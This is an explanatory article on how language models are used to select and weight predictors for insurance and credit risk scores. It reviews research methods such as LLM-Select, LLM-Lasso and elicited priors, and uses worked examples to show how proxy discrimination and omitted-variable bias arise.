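# Language models that choose predictors for risk scores, and the problem of proxy discrimination

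## Risk scores, predictors and where language models enter

A risk score is a number used to rank or price people by the loss they are likely to cause. Car insurers score drivers by expected claims, banks score borrowers by the chance of default, and some hospitals score patients by the chance of readmission within a month. The inputs to a score are its predictors, which are called features in machine learning and rating factors in insurance pricing. Traditionally, a firm's analysts chose them using experience and the firm's records of past losses.

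An analyst can now also ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which predictors matter and how much, before looking at a single claim. The model can answer because it has learned associations from a very large amount of text, such as a link between a kind of car and reckless driving. But the text also contains associations with race, sex, income and neighbourhood. The law restricts decisions based on protected attributes such as race and sex. Leaving those attributes out of the formula does not fully solve the problem, because other predictors can be statistically linked to them. A predictor with such a link is called a proxy, and postcode is the usual example. On one common definition, proxy discrimination is the use of a predictor whose value to the user comes at least partly from that link.

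### How a car insurance premium comes about

Suppose a car insurer has several years of records of its drivers and the cost of their claims. It first has to decide what to predict, the "target variable", and even this choice can favour one group over another. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, they score worse, however good they are at the job. The insurer in our example chooses to predict the yearly cost of claims.

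It then picks its predictors: annual mileage, past claims, credit tier (a band summarising how someone has handled debt), postcode and occupation. Each value of each predictor gets a factor, and the premium is a base rate multiplied by all the factors. With invented numbers, one driver's premium looks like this:

| Predictor | This driver | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | $600.00 |
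| Mileage | 15,000 a year | 1.10 | $660.00 |
| Past claims | one in three years | 1.25 | $825.00 |
| Credit tier | middle | 1.00 | $825.00 |
| Postcode | inner city | 1.20 | $990.00 |
| Occupation | nurse | 0.95 | $940.50 |

If the same driver fell into a poor credit tier with a factor of 1.30, the premium would rise to $1,222.65. Because the formula multiplies its factors, that 30% adds more dollars to a premium that is already high.

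The factors usually come from a generalised linear model (GLM), a statistical method that looks for the set of weights that together best match past losses. In pricing it typically works on a logarithmic scale:

log(expected loss) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

Here each x is a predictor and each b is its weight. A weight of 0.22 for a past claim corresponds to the factor of 1.25 in the table, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying factors. Insurers often model how frequently people claim separately from how much each claim costs, then add expenses and profit, which the base rate above already includes. Lenders similarly add up points on a scorecard and approve the loan if the total is above a cut-off.

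### Why the insurer cannot use everything

The records probably contain hundreds of columns, but the score uses only five because claims are rare and each extra weight needs claims to estimate it. If an occupation has 200 insured drivers and one in twenty claims in a year, the insurer expects ten claims. Chance commonly moves that number up or down by about three, so an occupation can look 30% worse than average by chance alone. With several hundred occupations in the file, some certainly will. A model fitted to these chance differences will match last year's claims very closely but predict next year's poorly.

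One standard remedy is LASSO, which fits the weights while adding a penalty proportional to their absolute size. A predictor that doesn't improve the fit enough to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero, which removes it from the score.

Another is to start from a Bayesian prior, a guess at a weight made before looking at the data, with a stated uncertainty. The analyst then combines the guess with the data, relying more on whichever is more precise. The estimate stays close to the guess when there are few claims and depends almost entirely on the data when there are many.

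Predictors are also often correlated, which allows one to act as a proxy for another. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, published *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*, a presentation on whether generative AI could check a pricing model. It uses an artificial car insurance dataset with a million rows and twelve predictors, including driver age, marital status and prior claims. The dataset's makers assumed that no predictors were correlated, which they called unrealistic. This makes the dataset unsuitable for studying proxy discrimination, because no predictor in it can stand in for another.

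### Five points of entry

A language model can propose or rank candidate predictors, set priors or penalties, generate new predictors, write the scoring code, or score people directly. In each case, the main issue is how far the insurer's own loss data can still override the model's output.

When an analyst only asks a language model to suggest predictors, a useless suggestion does little harm, because the fit will give it a weight near zero. Omitting a useful predictor is worse, because the fit can't give weight to a column that isn't there. Suppose high-mileage drivers cost an insurer $900 a year and low-mileage drivers $600, wherever they live, and that 70% of drivers in postcode A but only 30% in postcode B drive a lot. If the formula includes mileage, both postcodes should get the same factor, because postcode has no partial effect, meaning that losses don't vary with it when the other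 predictors are held fixed. If the formula leaves mileage out, it picks up the marginal effect of postcode, with nothing else held fixed. Drivers in A cost $810 on average and drivers in B $690, so A gets a surcharge of about 17%. Low-mileage drivers in A then pay more because their neighbours drive a lot, and if most of A's residents belong to one ethnic group, that group pays most of the surcharge.

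Asking for priors goes a step further. An elicited prior is a starting guess for a weight, with an uncertainty attached, that the analyst gets by asking a language model. Imagine the language model suggests that couriers deserve a weight of 0.20, give or take 0.10, while the insurer's few couriers show no extra risk at all, give or take 0.30. The standard formula weights each number by one over its squared uncertainty:

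(0.20 × 100 + 0 × 11.1) / (100 + 11.1) = 0.18

Couriers therefore pay a surcharge of about 20% that the firm's own records do not support. The whole surcharge is an imported association, meaning the part of a weight that comes from the language model rather than the firm's data. If the firm insured 36 times as many couriers, the uncertainty in the data would shrink to 0.05, the weight would fall to 0.04 and the surcharge to 4%. Loss data therefore correct a prior, but most slowly for small groups, about whom the insurer knows least. LASSO penalties have a similar effect. If a language model assigns a low penalty to one predictor and a high penalty to another, the first can enter the risk score on weaker evidence than the second.

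Generating new predictors is the use of language models that actuaries (the statisticians who price insurance) have described in most detail. *LLM feature engineering in insurance pricing*, published by Australia's Actuaries Institute, addresses the problem that car model has thousands of values, too many for a generalised linear model (GLM). A language model can sort them into risk groups in seconds, a task that would take an underwriter many hours by hand. In a small trial, Microsoft's Copilot rated four cars, including a Toyota Corolla and a Honda Civic Type R, for overall risk, for coolness, and for how likely each was to be a "boy racer" car, the sort people use for street racing. One answer came back as "Medium-High", which was not a permitted option. The analyst saves the answers as a lookup table and adds them to the pricing model as new columns. The article also suggests using language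 models to flag risky combinations of existing predictors, which are slow to find by hand in a GLM. It mentions, without recommending, the use of image-reading models to check street photographs for worn roof tiles.

The article's main reassurance is that fitting removes bad features, so there is little need to check the language model's facts. This is true of features that are only noise, but fitting tests only whether a feature predicts losses, so it also keeps features that do so through their link to a protected attribute. The article more or less concedes this when it warns that stereotypes have probably biased any model asked who drives a given car, and that features drawn from people's names are "a recipe for disaster".

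A second gap appears when a language model groups occupations. Suppose it sorts 800 job titles into five risk bands, and one band holds 900 couriers, who cost $600 a year each, and 100 cleaners, who cost $400. A model fitted to the loss data will price the band at $580, which is the correct average, but cleaners will pay 45% too much. The fit doesn't reveal this error because the model has only one weight for the whole band. An analyst could find it by comparing losses within the band, but the comparison would be unreliable with only 100 cleaners and a handful of claims, and small samples like this are why the insurer wanted bands.

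Some pricing models use embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar items close together. Which items count as similar depends on the data used to learn the embeddings. Burning Cost's *LLM feature engineering for insurance pricing* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, reviews actuarial research on embeddings learned from claims, which place two occupations close together if their claims look alike. Embeddings from a general-purpose language model place them close together if people write about them in similar ways. The post describes published work on using these general-purpose embeddings in insurance pricing as still sparse in early 2026.

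A language model has less room to rely on association when it extracts facts from documents. *Bridging Data Divides* (Filimonov, 2025) demonstrates a system that searches environmental site reports for passages on contaminants such as lead and asbestos, has a language model answer questions from those passages, and stores the answers as fields that a GLM can use. Anyone can check the answers against the source text. In *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing*, Dong and Quan (2025) turn a data vendor's text about businesses into rating features and industry classes for commercial insurance. Both papers are research demonstrations and do not document insurers' routine practice.

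Code is harder to classify. If a language model writes a program that fits a GLM, the weights still come from the loss data, but the language model has already chosen which columns to drop, how to fill in missing values and where to split mileage into bands. If it instead writes the points directly into the program (ten for a past claim, five for a certain postcode), loss data play no part unless someone later tests the program against them.

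Loss data has the least influence on risk scores when the language model assigns them directly. The model reads an application and returns a number, with no fitted weights to inspect. The insurer can later check whether people who scored 7 cost more than people who scored 6, and reset the price for each score. But two applicants who scored 7 will still pay the same, however different their true risks. To change who gets a 7, the insurer would have to retrain the language model on its own losses.

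### What insurers are known to do

The public evidence mostly concerns office work. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI, which includes language models. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% had implemented it and another 23% planned to within three years. Most applications were still proofs of concept. Of the reported uses, 64% were internal tools, such as those that extract data from medical reports, draft emails, or assist with coding and underwriting. EIOPA's summary lists no use of generative AI to pick rating factors or set prices.

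A Society of Actuaries survey from the summer of 2025 sampled a group closer to the people who build the scores. *SOA Member AI Survey* (Alaimo, 2025) found that, among members who used AI, 48.1% of those with up to ten years' experience generated code with it, against 28.7% of those with more. Half of the junior group and nearly 60% of the senior group used it for learning or brainstorming. Brainstorming might well include asking which predictors to try, but the survey had no separate category for that. Most respondents spent under five hours a week on AI and machine-learning tools combined. These figures are more than a year old and probably too low by now.

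Among individual companies, the American insurer Travelers has disclosed the most. Travelers (2026) announced in January that nearly 10,000 engineers, data scientists, analysts and product owners were getting assistants built on Anthropic's Claude, for work that includes developing machine-learning models. On 30 June Travelers (2026) announced TravelersLLM, its own language model for property and casualty insurance, which it says was trained on more than 3 million insurance documents. It credits the model with "enhancing underwriting analysis, accelerating research and model development". "Model development" could equally mean choosing predictors or tidying code, and the announcement does not mention rating factors. In Insurance Journal's *Travelers Builds Insurance-Specific LLM* (2026), the company's technology chief names underwriting, claims and service as uses. Allstate's plans are vaguer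 still. *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive told analysts that a system called ALLIE should make pricing more accurate but was not completely built or deployed.

Software vendors are moving more openly into the choice of predictors. Akur8, which sells pricing software, offers agents that flag problems with variables before modelling begins and change nothing without approval, according to FinTech Global's *What actuaries need to know about Agentic AI* (2026). The same article cites McKinsey figures of 0–2% for the adoption of AI agents in insurers' product development and strategy. Akur8 acknowledges in *Agentic AI for actuaries* that one flawed early assumption can carry through to variable selection and "ultimately the rates that reach policyholders". A vendor's description of its product is weak evidence of how many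 insurers use it.

In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators that insurers use AI in underwriting mostly to turn unstructured material into structured data. His impression came largely from conversations, since AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information (NAIC, 2026).

Language models have documented uses in writing code and extracting data. For choosing predictors, setting priors or pricing people directly, the public record contains only proposals, demonstrations and products. None of these surveys and announcements identifies a rate filing (the document in which a US insurer submits its rating plan to a state regulator) that relies on a language model's choice of predictors. But none of them set out to search the filings, so such a filing may exist. They also cover only insurers, and lenders' use of language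 models may be more or less advanced.

Better figures may come from a questionnaire that twelve US states have been piloting, but regulators will keep the answers confidential. The August draft asks insurers to count the AI models they use in ratemaking, with separate columns for GLMs and for generative or agentic systems. An ordinary GLM whose predictors were chosen with a chatbot's help would presumably go in the GLM column, so the count would not show the chatbot's role.

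## How a language model selects and weights predictors

Most published methods for choosing predictors with a language model give the model the names of a predictor and the outcome, perhaps with a sentence of description, but no loss records. The methods differ in the output they require from the model (a yes or no, a score, a ranking, or a weight) and in how they use that output in the risk score.

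### A yes or no for each predictor

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, about one predictor at a time. Their prompt describes the prediction task, gives a few solved examples with explanations, and ends with the name and description of a new predictor. The model has to continue with Y for important or N for not important. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the analyst can read off the probability of both answers and compute

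score = log p(Y) − log p(N)

A predictor is kept if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. If a car insurer's question about past claims yields probabilities of 0.80 for Y and 0.10 for N, the score is log 8, or about 2.1. If the question about the car's colour yields 0.20 and 0.60, the score is about −1.1. A threshold of zero would therefore keep past claims and exclude colour.

Choi and colleagues mixed columns from pairs of unrelated datasets and tested whether GPT-3 could pick out the ones that belonged to the task. It separated three of the four pairs completely. In the fourth, which mixed breast cancer measurements with census data on income, it also kept a few census columns, including gender and age. Both are related to breast cancer, so the mistake was sensible, but it shows how easily a model can select a protected attribute when text links it to the outcome.

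A harder test used census data to predict which Californians commute for more than 20 minutes. GPT-3 kept 59 of 281 columns. Logistic regression was 95% accurate with those columns, the same as with LASSO's selection and one point better than with every column. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, improved more, from 74% with every column to 83% with GPT-3's selection. Choi and colleagues warned that anyone who asks a language model about sensitive attributes must screen the output for biases learned in training.

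### Scores, rankings and choosing in steps

The makers of closed models often don't reveal token probabilities, so *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) uses only the model's written answers. It tests three ways of prompting the model.

In the first, the model gives each predictor an importance score between 0 and 1, with a reason, in a separate query. Because the model doesn't see the other candidates, Jeong and colleagues expected the score to capture marginal importance. Such scores can mislead an insurer with room for only a few predictors. In the earlier mileage example, postcode predicts losses only because it stands in for mileage, yet a model asked about postcode alone could reasonably score it highly. Postcode could then take the last place, leaving mileage out.

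Another way is to give the model the whole list of predictor names and ask it to rank them. The model could then place postcode lower because mileage is also on the list.

In the third method, the language model picks predictors one at a time. After each pick, the analyst fits a prediction model that includes the new predictor and measures its performance by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. The analyst then adds the result to the prompt and asks for the next predictor. This is the only one of the three methods in which the language model receives any information from the data, and it receives only a single performance figure per step.

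Jeong and colleagues compared these methods with LASSO and other statistical selectors on 14 small datasets, each with roughly 10 to 70 predictors after processing. Two of the datasets concern credit. One covers 1,000 bank clients, and the other records whether about 120,000 people fell into serious financial distress within two years. Another dataset, COMPAS, covers 6,172 criminal defendants and comes from a 2016 investigation of racial bias in a score used to predict reoffending. The researchers kept between 10% and 100% of the predictors, fitted a simple regression on them, and measured how well it predicted new cases. They included four datasets that appeared after the models' training data ended, to guard against memorised answers.

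GPT-4 was competitive with LASSO under all three ways of asking, although it had never seen the training data. On one of the newer datasets, about YouTube channels, GPT-4's scores beat LASSO, the best of the statistical methods there. The three ways gave very similar results on most datasets, so showing GPT-4 the other candidates or the cross-validation results made little difference. Smaller models were much less reliable. The smallest, a version of Meta's Llama 2, did little better than random selection on data about basketball players.

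The larger test used four census datasets and three sets of intensive-care records, each with about 3,000 features after processing. It relied only on GPT-4's separate scores. Among selections of the top 30% of predictors, GPT-4's was the best overall on the census data, ahead of LASSO, and level with one of the strongest statistical methods on the intensive-care data. The intensive-care records are not public, so GPT-4 could not simply have remembered them.

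All of these results measure prediction, and don't show whether the selected predictors burden one group more than another. Jeong and colleagues admitted that they had no ready way to control this. When an algorithm selects predictors from data, an analyst can select separately for each group, or add a fairness term to the quantity that the algorithm optimises. An analyst who prompts a language model has no such quantity to adjust. The prompt can include "avoid proxies for race", but nothing guarantees that the model will comply. Jeong and colleagues suggested combining the language model with data-driven selection, or having a person review its choices, and left the fairness problem to later research.

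### What later comparisons found

The LLM-Select results date from 2024 and come from models of the GPT-4 generation. Most later studies find that a language model can identify useful predictors from their names, but they differ on whether it does so better than statistical methods.

Li, Tan and Liu (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, tested whether language models select predictors better from descriptions of them or from up to 128 sample values of each predictor with the outcome. Descriptions worked better in nearly every case. In the classification tasks, all four models made worse selections from samples when the number of samples rose from 64 to 128. The selections were judged by AUROC, the chance that a prediction model ranks a random positive case (such as a defaulter) above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. With full datasets, GPT-4's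 selections from descriptions reached 0.783, between two statistical methods at 0.779 and 0.798.

In October 2026, Memar, Wang and Agah reported a less favourable comparison in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* They gave open models the names of predictors and summary statistics such as averages and ranges. On three classification datasets, LASSO's selections averaged an AUROC of 0.910, against 0.878 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.819 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On three regression datasets, the Llama model beat LASSO, but keeping every predictor did slightly better than either. The statistical methods had an unfair advantage because they had seen the test cases. In a stricter rerun without that advantage, they still clearly beat a specially trained version of the Qwen model. Both open models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late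 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how those would perform.

Memar and colleagues shuffled the column names, so that each name was attached to the wrong data, and left the summary statistics in place. In a house-price dataset, the small Qwen model then chose some of the same names as before, but none of the same columns. The share of price variation explained by its selection fell from 89% to 54%. The model was relying on the names, even when the statistics beside them described other columns.

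Some researchers have tried to improve the answers by making several copies of a model argue. In the system that Bal-Ghaoui and Sabri (2025), in *LLM-FS-Agent*, built to detect attacks on computer networks, an "initiator" scores a predictor from its name, a "refiner" adjusts the score using statistics, and a "challenger" argues against the first score and proposes another. A "judge" then combines the last two:

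final score = a × refined score + (1 − a) × challenged score

The judge also chooses a and has to justify the choice. The debate left accuracy almost unchanged. With one standard classifier, the AUROC averaged over five small models was 0.974 with the debate and 0.975 with LLM-Select. But the debate produces a written argument for each predictor, which a reviewer could read. A lender could also tell the challenger to look for proxies, although its only instruction in the published prompt is to give one or two counterarguments.

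Feedback from data seems to help more. *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026) combines a language model, as decision maker and reviewer, with reinforcement learning, which searches by trial and error. On one dataset of 1,151 samples, it was 76.7% accurate, compared with 61.2% for LASSO and 72.4% for the best rival method. *LLM-Driven Reasoning for Constraint-Aware Feature Selection in Industrial Systems* (2026) reports gains from choosing predictors in steps, in a system that predicts how users respond to notifications. Neither paper tested its method on insurance or credit data.

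### Lower penalties for favoured predictors

The methods so far end with a list, and a separate fit then decides the weights. Other methods carry the language model's opinion into the fit itself. LLM-Lasso, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by lowering LASSO's penalty for predictors that the language model considers important. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, write its objective as follows, here in the notation of the pricing formula above:

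minimise ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ^(−η) |bⱼ|

The first part measures how badly the formula fits the outcomes y. In the second, λ sets the overall penalty, wⱼ is the language model's importance rating for predictor j, and η sets how much the ratings affect the penalty. When η = 0, every predictor has the same penalty and the method is ordinary LASSO. When η = 1, a predictor rated 3 is penalized a third as heavily as one rated 1. The language model receives only descriptions and returns the ratings. Cross-validation on the firm's data determines η and λ.

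A small example shows what this does to a car insurer's score. Assume that the predictors are uncorrelated and on a common scale, with postcode turned into a number such as population density. LASSO then moves each weight towards zero by an amount proportional to its penalty, and stops at zero. Say that amount is 0.06 for ordinary LASSO, and that η = 1:

| Predictor | Weight from the data alone | Language model's rating | Weight with ordinary LASSO | Weight with LLM-Lasso |
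|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past claims | 0.20 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Postcode | 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Paying monthly | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence for postcode and for paying monthly is equally strong, and ordinary LASSO drops both. When LASSO uses the language model's ratings, it keeps postcode. If postcode's weight of 0.03 applies to one standard deviation of density, a driver two standard deviations above the average pays about 6% more. The insurer's records also contain weak evidence of this effect, so it doesn't come from the language model alone.

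In this simple case, a low penalty can't create a weight for a predictor that has no effect in the data, but it can determine which of two correlated predictors gets the weight. If postcode and mileage carry nearly the same information, the formula fits about equally well with either, so the weight goes to the one with the lower penalty. A high rating for postcode could therefore make it a proxy for mileage even though mileage is in the file.

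Cross-validation doesn't always set η near zero when the ratings are poor, though it should. Skinner and colleagues simulated 1,000 predictors, of which 20 mattered, with only 100 or 250 cases, and varied the ratings from random to perfect. With poor ratings, LLM-Lasso's errors in the weights were up to 1.64 times those of ordinary LASSO. Good ratings helped a great deal. Most insurers have far more cases per predictor, so the harm from poor ratings and the benefit from good ones would probably both be smaller for them.

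### From ratings to probabilities

Skinner and colleagues' own method, the LLM Sparsity Prior, uses the ratings differently. It builds on a "spike-and-slab" model, in which every predictor is either out of the formula, with a weight of exactly zero, or in it, with a weight to be estimated. Before looking at the data, the analyst gives each predictor a probability of being in. Normally this is the same for all of them. Here it depends on the rating:

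θⱼ = s × wⱼ^η / (average of all wₖ^η)

θⱼ is the inclusion probability of predictor j and s is the overall share of predictors expected to matter. With s = 0.3, η = 1 and the ratings in the table, past claims and postcode each start at 39% and paying monthly at 13%. In terms of odds, paying monthly then needs evidence about four times as strong as postcode does to end up equally likely to be in the score.

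Skinner and colleagues ask for ratings on a short scale because language models are better at comparing predictors than at estimating exact numbers. In a study of kidney injury, when they asked a language model for probabilities directly, the results were worse than those of methods that used no language model.

The method also has a better way to ignore bad ratings. It treats η as unknown and, in the recommended version, gives η = 0 a prior probability of one half. If the ratings conflict with the data, the estimate of η can move to zero, where all predictors start equal. In the simulations, the method did about as well with random ratings as the same model without a language model, and good ratings cut the error in the weights to about a quarter of that model's error.

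This safeguard can fail for proxies. The same η applies to all predictors, so if the ratings are accurate for mileage, past claims and a dozen others, a high η will fit the data best, and an unjustified rating for postcode will gain influence too. And, as with any fit, nothing in the data counts against a predictor that works through its link to race.

### Asking for the weights themselves

Elicited priors go furthest, because the language model states what it thinks each weight should be. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, ask for a best guess and a standard deviation for every predictor. Since the answer can change with the wording, they have a language model rephrase both halves of the prompt ten times and use all 100 combinations. The prior for a weight is then a mixture of 100 bell curves:

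p(b) = Σₖ πₖ N(b; μₖ, σₖ²), for k = 1 to 100

μₖ and σₖ are the guess and the standard deviation from wording k, and the shares πₖ add up to one. Averaging the guesses would hide disagreement, but a mixture keeps it. Take the couriers from the earlier example, and imagine that wordings with 60% of the total share give a weight of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the rest give 0 and 0.05. The mixture has an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is wider than either answer. As claims come in, belief shifts towards whichever group of answers fits them better. Rephrasing does nothing, though, about an association that appears under every wording.

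Capstick and colleagues tested the method on one artificial and five medical datasets, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On every task, at least one of the three gave better predictions than a standard prior centred on zero. The most practical result was for urinary infections in people with dementia, where each label requires a urine test. With elicited priors, the prediction model reached its best accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study. GPT-3.5 did not help on heart disease, but it did no harm either, because many of its answers were just the standard prior.

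### When the population changes

In AutoElicit, the standard deviations that the language model states determine how much weight its knowledge gets. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, October 2026) uses the data to set that weight instead. It also tests a situation familiar to insurers, in which the people being scored differ from those in the records, as when a firm enters a new region.

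They asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each with and without a reasoning step, for 50 complete sets of weights per dataset. The prompts described the training population but not the one used for testing. The average answer for a predictor, mⱼ, became its target, and in one version the spread of the answers, σⱼ, set how firmly to hold the weight there:

minimise misfit to the data + ½ λ Σⱼ (bⱼ − mⱼ)² / σⱼ²

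When every target is zero and every spread is equal, this is ridge regression, a common method that pulls all weights towards zero. Ridge regression served as the comparison. λ was set by cross-validation on the training population. The table gives the best average improvement among the versions that the procedure selected. For yes-or-no outcomes, the table uses log loss, a measure of how good the predicted probabilities are.

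| Outcome | Trained on | Tested on | Training rows | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Newer housing | Older housing | 284 | 7.9% lower squared error |
| Cancer deaths by county | US South | Rest of the US | 1,106 | 2.4% lower squared error |
| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary and Switzerland | 242 | 12.4% lower log loss |
| Diabetes | Age 29 or under | Over 29 | 316 | 3.5% lower log loss |
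| Income | Private sector | Other sectors | 27,124 | None |

The diabetes figure is statistically uncertain. For heart disease, the ranking of patients barely changed and only the probabilities improved. That would still matter to an insurer, because prices depend on the probabilities. On three of the datasets (house prices, heart disease and diabetes), the elicited weights helped at least as much in the original population as in the new one, so they were mainly compensating for scarce data. Only the cancer data showed a gain specific to the new population, so these results give little support for using a language model to set prices in a new market.

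With 27,000 rows, cross-validation chose a λ so low that the elicited weights had practically no effect. A large car insurer would probably get the same result. Because one λ covers all predictors, the elicited weight for couriers would then have practically no effect either, even if the firm insured very few of them. A prior of fixed strength, as in AutoElicit, would keep most of its influence on the estimate for such a small group.

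To test whether the models' answers mattered, Langseth and colleagues moved the elicited weights to the wrong predictors or flipped their signs at random. The original weights did significantly better than the altered ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. But the prompts included the researchers' hints about the direction of the main effects, so some of the useful knowledge may have come from the researchers. Four of the datasets are also old public benchmarks that the models may have seen in training.

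The choice of model also mattered. On every dataset, the worst of the 48 combinations of language model and prior did worse than ridge regression. Cross-validation avoided the worst combinations but didn't find the best. In the house-price data, one model gave each of four predictors, out of eleven, the same weight in all 50 answers. The formula divides by the spread of the answers, which was zero for these predictors, so it held their weights almost fixed whatever the data showed. Identical answers may reflect solid knowledge or a memorised dataset, and the method treats the weights as nearly certain in either case.

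The house-price data originally had a twelfth predictor, calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each area. Langseth and colleagues removed it on ethical grounds, and the best average improvement fell by about a third, from 11.5% to 7.9%. The weights for the other eleven predictors still came from prompts that had included the removed predictor.

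## How social associations get into the weights

When a language model suggests a weight for a predictor without seeing loss records, it can draw only on associations learned from text. The insurer's records can also link a predictor to a protected group. If poor credit raises a premium, an analyst needs to know where the surcharge came from, because more claims data will correct the language model's contribution but not a link in the records.

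*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the language model's role. It measures which inputs an elicited prior depends on, which kind of effect the prior describes, and whether asking the model again improves it. It does not measure social bias itself, and none of its data come from insurance.

### An audit of elicited priors

The prompt asks the model to act as an expert statistician without seeing the dataset. It gives each predictor's name and a short description, and asks for a best guess at its weight, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered three times on each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, answered on those datasets and everything else, so most of the findings below rest on it alone.

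Zou and Liu then fitted regressions to as few as 20 cases, with the elicited prior and with ordinary priors centred on zero, and compared how well each predicted new cases. The models might remember old public datasets, so Zou and Liu also collected 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, after both models' training data ended. With regressions fitted to 20 sales, the elicited prior cut prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best ordinary prior. The gain fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and had disappeared by 100.

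For a broader test, they wrote down a rule for selecting datasets before retrieving any. The rule produced 18 problems, again with 20 cases each. The elicited prior helped on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, did harm on four, by 9% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. The comparison was strict, because the elicited prior was compared with whichever ordinary prior turned out best on each problem, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance. Two of the four harmful cases were also simulated datasets whose descriptions did not match how the numbers had been generated. Still, the benefit is modest and limited to very small samples, which might include a car insurer's records on couriers but not its full file.

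### What the names contribute

Zou and Liu also replaced every name with a label such as "feature_1" and every description with a neutral phrase. Claude then returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, so its answers contained no information about any predictor. Gemini's guesses were zero or close to it on all 28 problems. When the prompt forbade zeros, Gemini mostly alternated between positive and negative weights, starting with a positive one, regardless of the dataset. Its signs were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

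Another test kept the real names but attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. On 17 of the 28 problems the answers hardly changed, so the model was relying on the names. Where the names meant nothing, as in a dataset with columns called X1 to X8, the answers followed the misplaced descriptions. In the worst case, the resulting predictions were 53% worse than those made with a neutral prior.

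The models can do more than recall published results. Zou and Liu made up three problems from physics and economics, described each setting without giving the formula, and added irrelevant predictors. Gemini got the sign of every relevant weight right and gave every irrelevant predictor a weight of exactly zero, although the sizes of the relevant weights were often far from correct.

An insurer could hide its column names to keep social associations out of the answers, but it would also lose the model's useful knowledge. If it leaves the names in, whatever the model associates with "credit tier" or "postcode" can affect the weight. This may include associations with race or income, but that is an inference from these tests, which did not look for them.

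### Marginal answers to a question about partial effects

The weights in a regression are partial effects, which hold the other predictors fixed. The prompt asked for these weights, but the answers looked more like marginal effects, which don't hold the other predictors fixed. On a diabetes dataset, the answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the slopes from single-predictor regressions, but at only 0.44 to 0.61 with the weights from the full regression.

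On a partly artificial dataset of Californian house prices, the difference between marginal and partial effects accounted for 97% of Gemini's squared error, compared with about 12% for a direction chosen at random. The share for diabetes was 76%, but that estimate was unstable, so Zou and Liu claim this explanation only for the Californian data. A likely reason for the pattern is that people mostly write about simple comparisons, such as drivers with poor credit claiming more often, and rarely about the effect of credit with a particular set of other predictors held fixed.

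Zou and Liu gave Gemini the correlations between all the predictors and told it to hold the others fixed, but on the real Californian data this only reduced the share of the error in the marginal direction from 98% to 96%. Using algebra to convert the answers to partial effects made predictions worse on every dataset they tried. A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, did better on the partly artificial data. Its answers tracked the partial effects (0.96) more closely than the marginal ones (0.87), though most of its remaining error was still in the marginal direction. So stronger models may make this mistake less.

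### How loss data alone can create a proxy

A small example shows why the difference matters for proxies. Suppose a driver's expected loss depends on mileage and on membership of a protected group, but not on credit tier. The group may matter because its members live near more dangerous roads that the insurer doesn't record. All the predictors are on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a higher tier means poorer credit:

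loss = 0.30 × mileage + 0.20 × group + 0 × tier + noise

Mileage is unrelated to the other two, while tier and group have a correlation of 0.5. A driver whose tier is one standard deviation higher is then, on average, half a standard deviation higher on group, and each standard deviation of group adds 0.20 to the loss. The marginal slope of tier is therefore

0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10

A regression on mileage and tier also gives 0.10 for tier, because the two are unrelated. A regression that includes group gives 0.20 for group and 0 for tier. If the insurer leaves group out, as the law may require, drivers with poor credit pay a surcharge only because poor credit is correlated with group. This happens without a language model and with accurate records.

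Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the general formula for a regression with one permitted predictor x that leaves out a protected attribute s:

fitted weight of x = true weight of x + β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

Here β is the effect of s on the outcome. The formula does not depend on the number of records, so collecting more of them does not remove the bias. The bias disappears only if s has no effect on the outcome or is uncorrelated with x. In Žliobaitė's example, a society pays 100 more for each year of education and 500 less to immigrants, who on average have less education. A regression of pay on education alone gives 128 per year instead of 100, so anyone who uses it to recommend salaries will underpay people with little education, many of them immigrants.

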